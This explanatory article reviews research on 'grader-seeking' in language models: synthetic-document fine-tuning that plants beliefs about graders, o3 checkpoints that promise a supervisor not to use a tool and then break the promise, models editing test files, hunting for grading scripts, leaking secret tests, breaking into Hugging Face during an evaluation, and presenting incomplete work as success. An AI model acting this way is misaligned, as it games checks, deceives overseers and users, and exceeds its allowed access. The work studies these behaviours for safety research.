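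In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the exact training instruction again, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Training on a model's own outputs is closer to reinforcement learning, so the lower figure is probably more relevant. When given an instruction with the opposite meaning, the model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment.

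Models do not always respond to the meaning of a trigger. The researchers inoculated models against adopting a Hitler persona with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The persona returned nearly every time the models received that instruction again. In some models, it also returned often when they were told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. These models responded to something like the wording of the trigger, much as the if-then rule responds to a style guide regardless of its purpose.

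An inoculation prompt can describe the grader. Wichers and colleagues used one stating that the environment judges the model on whether a given test passes, even if the code does not solve the general problem. A model that cheats under this instruction is acting on a statement about its scoring rule, and training rewards it for doing so. That might make it more attentive to such statements on other tasks, which is what worries people who expect grader-seeking. An evaluation that measures blackmail, deception and cooperation with misuse would not necessarily detect this change.

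## Grader inference measured in frontier language models

Højmark and colleagues measure grader-seeking directly by changing what a model believes about its grader and recording whether its behaviour changes. A grader-seeking model should adjust to the new belief, while one that follows a fixed if-then rule should behave as before.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Stating a belief in the prompt is the simplest way to give it to a model, but it might not work for the beliefs in this study. They are false and often implausible, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops, so a model might not accept them. A capable model might also recognise the statement as part of a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

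The researchers instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains the model further on invented articles, memos, transcripts and textbooks that treat a claim as true. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens (short pieces of text). The documents described what somebody rewards or prefers, but did not show AI systems acting on it, because the model might then have copied that behavior.

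A first version, which instilled one claim at a time, did not reveal whom a model was trying to please. Models shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents named. In one trial, the researchers gave documents about a fictional EU regulation requiring list comprehensions to a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model began writing comprehensions, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with EU law.

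The final version gives the model two parties with opposite wishes. Let $f$ be the use of list comprehensions and $\neg f$ the use of ordinary loops. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader $G$ rewards comprehensions and another party $D$, such as the developer, prefers loops. A second copy trains on the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions:

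$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the developer has a negative gap. A gap near zero could mean that the model ignores both or gives them equal weight.

A rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers report many results as differences in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% are both about one unit.

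The experiments set the grader against the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional EU law. The two sides differed on whether code should use comprehensions or loops, use single or double quotation marks, and catch errors or stop when one occurs. None of these choices is correct in itself, so a consistent shift towards one side probably reflects whose preference the model is following.

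### The rise across o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capability and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style choice and both directions. They then tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task, of which four were fairly ordinary and ten placed a small programming job inside a dilemma, such as whether to disable a system that monitors the model. Here they scored only the style of the code.

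On average, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. Højmark and colleagues calculated the probability that each gap had grown. The table shows these probabilities for the four ordinary tasks and for the average over all 14.

| Task | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
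| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average over 14 tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The rise was uneven. The gap against users probably shrank on the ethical-dilemma task, where the probability of a rise was 0.171, and the evidence for a rise on the longer exercises is weak. For the three pairings without the grader, the probabilities that the average gap rose were 0.623, 0.835 and 0.980, so some of those gaps probably grew too, though by less.

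These probabilities account for the limited number of answers from each copy, but not for variation between fine-tuning runs. To estimate that variation, the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the final rates were within 4 points of each other. That is reassuring, but the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents and used an earlier version of the method.

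Another possible explanation for the rise is that later checkpoints consider the documents more in their reasoning. On the ten dilemma tasks, among the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. A model that recalls a preference more often will follow it more often, even if its tendency to favor graders hasn't changed. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. However, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each dilemma task, and none on several of them.

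Also, on the four ordinary tasks, the models' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences but almost never those of users, the leadership or the EU, although the models could usually state those preferences when asked directly. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that graders like single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones, and it used single ones. It may not have noticed any conflict, so this is weaker evidence than a deliberate choice of the grader over the developer would be.

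Recalling the grader so readily may itself be a sign of grader-seeking. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership recalled the EU's preference only 27% of the time when the documents also included a competing preference for the leadership. After training on the same EU documents alone, it recalled the EU's preference every time, so it could learn the fact but tended to answer with the leadership's preference when both were present.

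The rise fits Meinke's model, in which varied training favours reasoning about reward, but it does not test that model because it comes from a single run that did not vary the number of environments.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

A second set of documents, about honesty, described situations in which a rule blocks a task. The grader rewards either secretly breaking the rule to finish the task or admitting that the task cannot be done, and OpenAI's leadership always wants the opposite.

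In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The researchers ran about 300 attempts per condition and measured how often the model promised and then used the tool anyway.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
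| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap is 16 points (about 0.7 in log-odds) at the early checkpoint and 78 points (about 4.2) at the late one. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

A transcript from the late checkpoint shows a clearer conflict than the one about quotation marks. The model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, and decided to make the promise and break it. It called this deception in its reasoning. The researchers picked the transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this way.

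The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any of the documents, and learning that the grader rewards finishing changed that rate little. Learning the opposite cut the rate to 9%, even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint thus behaved by default as though finishing earned points, which would be a sensible belief after training that mostly scored finished code. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made any model more honest.

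This result matters most for safety, because a developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model keeps its promises. It is also narrow, because the documents described situations much like the test and the researchers compared only two checkpoints.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows what o3 was optimising for, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. The training examples showed the model acting on one party's wishes in workplaces where the three parties disagreed. These examples did not include the style choices used in the later test.

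On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. The model trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the grader and the user preferred different kinds of loop. On the other three tasks, the method still worked for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to the training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this model was the least thoroughly trained of the three. That explanation is plausible, but a method with a slight bias towards the grader, regardless of the model, would produce the same pattern. Such a bias would matter less for the o3 result, which compares checkpoints.

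A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks scored by unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood Research had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack faster and reasoned about reward more openly.

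The documents never mentioned editing test files, and nobody had rewarded either model for using comprehensions. The larger gap therefore suggests that training on one kind of cheating made the models more responsive to graders in general. This is good evidence against the view that reinforcement learning on tests only teaches narrow tricks, though the effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5.

The researchers list several limits:

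- They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times to get reliable results, so if a new model showed no gap, the cause could be the method.
- Most of the tasks are short and simple, unlike the long projects where grader-seeking would do the most damage.
- Fine-tuning on millions of tokens of invented text may change a model in ways other than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after.
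- Some party they did not test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does.

Future models may also notice that the documents are false. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected this and found one, in which the model wondered whether the information about graders was a distraction. The search could not detect doubts that a model left unstated.

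### What models say about their graders

Models also mention their graders even when their beliefs have not been altered. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without stating any reasoning about a grader. Another language model assigned these labels, and the researchers regard it as a noisy judge.

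Neither rate rose clearly between the early and the late checkpoint. But on the tests where the model could run commands, the late checkpoint searched for the grader more often. Such searches occurred in a quarter to a third of attempts. In one small environment, the researchers left a grading script, grader.py, among the project's files. One model found that the script checked for a particular way of parsing text, and added code that did this, although the task didn't need it.

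Højmark and colleagues cite similar behaviour in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in June 2026 that the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

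The researchers also ran the contrastive test with the opposing preferences stated in the prompt. When they instructed a model to please one party above all, the test identified that party. Both o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader's stated preference, but the shift did not grow with training and was often larger at the early checkpoint. On five further tests with the information in the prompt, the early checkpoint looked more reward-seeking on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the fifth.

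They think the main cause is *metagaming*, reasoning about oversight or feedback that the task itself does not mention. The term comes from a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who also worked on the contrastive study. They found that metagaming became more common over the same o3 run. For example, a model given an ordinary capability test might decide not to cheat because someone may be monitoring its actions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya consider such reasoning useful in many situations and harmless in itself, though a model would need it to get around its monitors.

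Metagaming and grader-seeking can occur separately. A model may think at length about who is watching and then ignore that person's wishes. In a few transcripts, the model treated the stated grader preference as a trap and chose the other side. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that did receive safety training, did this more often than the o3 checkpoints. When the researchers put the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in the two pairings. After they added a short label that looked like part of a test system, the gaps fell to −9 and −5.

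A model that picks the user's preferred style over the grader's might still be grader-seeking. If it does so because it thinks the real evaluators reward loyalty to users, it is trying to please a different grader from the one in the prompt. A test that names the grader in the prompt cannot distinguish this model from one that cares about users.

A simpler explanation for the missing rise is that the late checkpoint follows instructions less well in general. It scored lower than the early one on IFEval, a standard test of instruction-following unrelated to graders, and a less responsive model has smaller gaps on every pairing. It is also possible that grader-seeking did not grow. The researchers find this less likely, partly because they expected more reinforcement learning to increase grader-seeking, but they concede that the prompt results fit either explanation. So they trust the fine-tuning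 method more than the prompt method partly because of an expectation that the study was supposed to test. The results on Redwood Research's models are better support, because the researchers had no part in training those models.

### Signs of grader awareness inside Claude models

If a model detects its grader but doesn't write about it, neither its behaviour nor its stated reasoning will reveal this. Anthropic has looked for such awareness in the internal activity of its Claude models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the company's report on the model's tests and risks) describes a monitor that reads this activity. It found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, including cases where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

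Højmark and colleagues note that such results concern awareness, which a model can have without acting on it, just as a student who knows that an essay will be marked may still write what they believe. A rate of 5% therefore does not mean that the model aimed at its grader in 5% of episodes.

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported results from *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's internal activity. The probes showed that the model represents environments where cheating is easy differently from those where it is hard. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Most of the awareness Anthropic found looked like a passive belief that the work would be graded, but in some cases the model seemed to act deliberately to satisfy the grader.

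To test whether grader awareness affects behaviour, the researchers used *steering*, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's internal activity while it works. When they suppressed the direction for grader awareness, the model showed fewer of the habits that its graders reward, and its training reward fell. So the model's internal representation of its grader contributed to its score, which a probe alone could not have shown. Mikulik and colleagues could not establish this for their small networks.

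The effects were modest, however. Suppressing grader awareness mostly removed habits of style and presentation, some of them unwanted, and did not make the model noticeably more misaligned. The representations were less active in ordinary use than in training. When Anthropic made its training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the same coding habits changed considerably although grader awareness fell only a little, so these habits also depend on other things.

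The Claude findings, together with the o3 results, make it more likely that awareness of graders grows with reinforcement learning at more than one company. But the two companies measured different things, and neither has published a comparison with the other's method.

### Reflexes or flexible pursuit

People who use these models every day sometimes find it hard to see them as grader-seekers. One critic distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex is a habit that scored well in training and persists where it no longer serves a purpose, whereas a model flexibly pursuing reward would drop the habit once it stopped earning reward.

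The critic's main example is the tendency of coding assistants to present incomplete work as a success. This may fool some users, but others say they dislike it and want to know what went wrong. Claude Opus agrees that such a user would prefer an honest report, and then does the same thing again. If it were trying to please this user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was pleased, it should have changed its behaviour after learning what the user wanted. The critic also observes that a model pursuing only the score would waste huge amounts of time on tactics that work only in training, and would be much less useful than current models.

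Others explain the same mixture of helpful and ruthless behaviour as something like split personas. They think a model has a helpful character from earlier training and a separate tendency to pursue reward, and that context determines which takes over. The critic rejects this too, arguing that the helpful character is in tension with a heap of unrelated habits that do not amount to a second character with a goal.

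One of the researchers behind the contrastive study replied that the evidence against the reflex view keeps growing across models. They pointed out that many users see models cheat on everyday programming work fairly regularly, and that the study shows models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. The critic answered that they already accepted this last point. They claim that models pursue the score flexibly in some contexts, mostly those that resemble training, and that much of the bad behaviour in ordinary use is reflexive. The two positions are therefore much closer than the argument suggests.

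The contrastive study's measurements of pursuit support the view that it is flexible, since a reflex for writing comprehensions would not reverse when the model learns that graders now prefer loops. The study's other results support reflexes. When asked plainly which style a group prefers, Redwood Research's cheating version of gpt-oss-120b failed to answer in 23 of 96 attempts. In those attempts, it typically decided that it had to search a code repository or the web first, although the chat offered neither. This model also had one of the largest grader gaps in the study, so the same model can pursue the grader's wishes flexibly in one situation and repeat a useless habit in another. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model allows for such mixtures.

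The critic finds GPT-5.6 Sol very good at software design, which is hard to score automatically, and takes this as a sign that training on checkable tasks improves general skill more than it spreads bad habits. The researcher replies that companies commonly have one model grade another's work against a written list of criteria, so they may well score software design directly during training.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that the same training could produce both kinds of behaviour. When a grader is simple and easy to guess, a model gains by aiming at its particular checks. When the grader applies many criteria and the prompt looks like a real user's request, the best guess about what scores well may be close to what the user wants. This matches the theory, in which the best policy does as well as it can across all the possible scorers when no cue separates them. If those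 scorers are a broad enough mixture of careful graders, that would often mean doing good work.

Researchers could test the reflex view by applying the contrastive method to the habits that annoy users. They would teach one copy of a model that graders reward confident claims of success and another that graders punish them, then give both ordinary requests that do not resemble training tasks. If the two copies exaggerate equally often, the habit is probably a reflex. If the second copy becomes candid, the habit depends at least partly on a belief about the grader.

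### An experiment that would test Bayesian updating

The contrastive study gives a model a belief about its grader and measures how the model acts on it. The Bayes-optimality argument also depends on how the model forms that belief from evidence. A model could follow a grader's known preferences and still be poor at inferring them. The results show that sensitivity to beliefs about graders grew in one line of models, but not that these models weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

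The documents also make claims without qualification, for example that the grader rewards comprehensions. Bayes' rule makes its distinctive predictions when the evidence is uncertain, because the policy must then combine how common each scorer is, how reliable each cue is and how much is at stake. The earlier example with two scorers gives exact predictions of this kind.

In that example, the odds of review against tests start at 0.25, and honest work is the better choice once they exceed about 0.56. Suppose two cues, such as a note in the project's history and an unusual file name, are each 1.8 times as common in reviewed projects as in tested ones, independently of each other. One cue raises the odds to 0.45, which is too low to change the best action. Both together raise them to 0.81, so a Bayes-optimal assistant that sees both cues works honestly.

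Changing the payoffs should move the threshold even if the cues stay the same. If honest work scored 0.8 under the tests instead of 0.5, it would be the better choice whenever the odds of review exceeded about 0.22. The starting odds are 0.25, so the assistant should work honestly even without a cue.

An experiment could run as follows:

1. Researchers take early and late checkpoints from the same training run, and train copies of each a little further on coding tasks with two hidden scorers. They control how often each scorer appears and what each one pays, which lets them calculate the best policy.
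2. They teach each copy about the two new cues through synthetic documents that state how common the cues are under each scorer. The cues never appear in the rewarded tasks, so no copy can have learned a reflex for them.
3. They freeze the weights and test each copy with neither cue, one cue and both, under several settings of the cues' reliability and the scorers' payoffs.
4. They compare each copy's choices with the calculated optimum.

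A copy that shifts as much for a weak cue as for a strong one is responding to the cue's presence, not its reliability. One that responds to the cues' reliability but ignores the payoffs is forming beliefs without using them to maximise the score. To check that a failure does not come from the documents, the researchers would also ask each copy directly how likely a reviewer is. A copy that gives the right probability but still chooses badly is failing to act correctly on its beliefs, not failing to form them.

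Real models are noisy, so the share of honest answers would more likely rise gradually than switch suddenly at odds of 0.56. The useful measures are how steep the rise is and whether its midpoint moves when the payoffs change. If stronger training brings policies closer to the optimum, the late checkpoint's midpoint should lie nearer the calculated threshold than the early checkpoint's. If the late checkpoint instead has a larger grader gap but its midpoint is just as far from the threshold, training has made the model respond more to the grader without improving its inference about it.

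The researchers could add a user who asks for honest work regardless of the grader. If an assistant inferred its grader well and still did as the user asked, that would show that this ability need not lead to pursuing the score.
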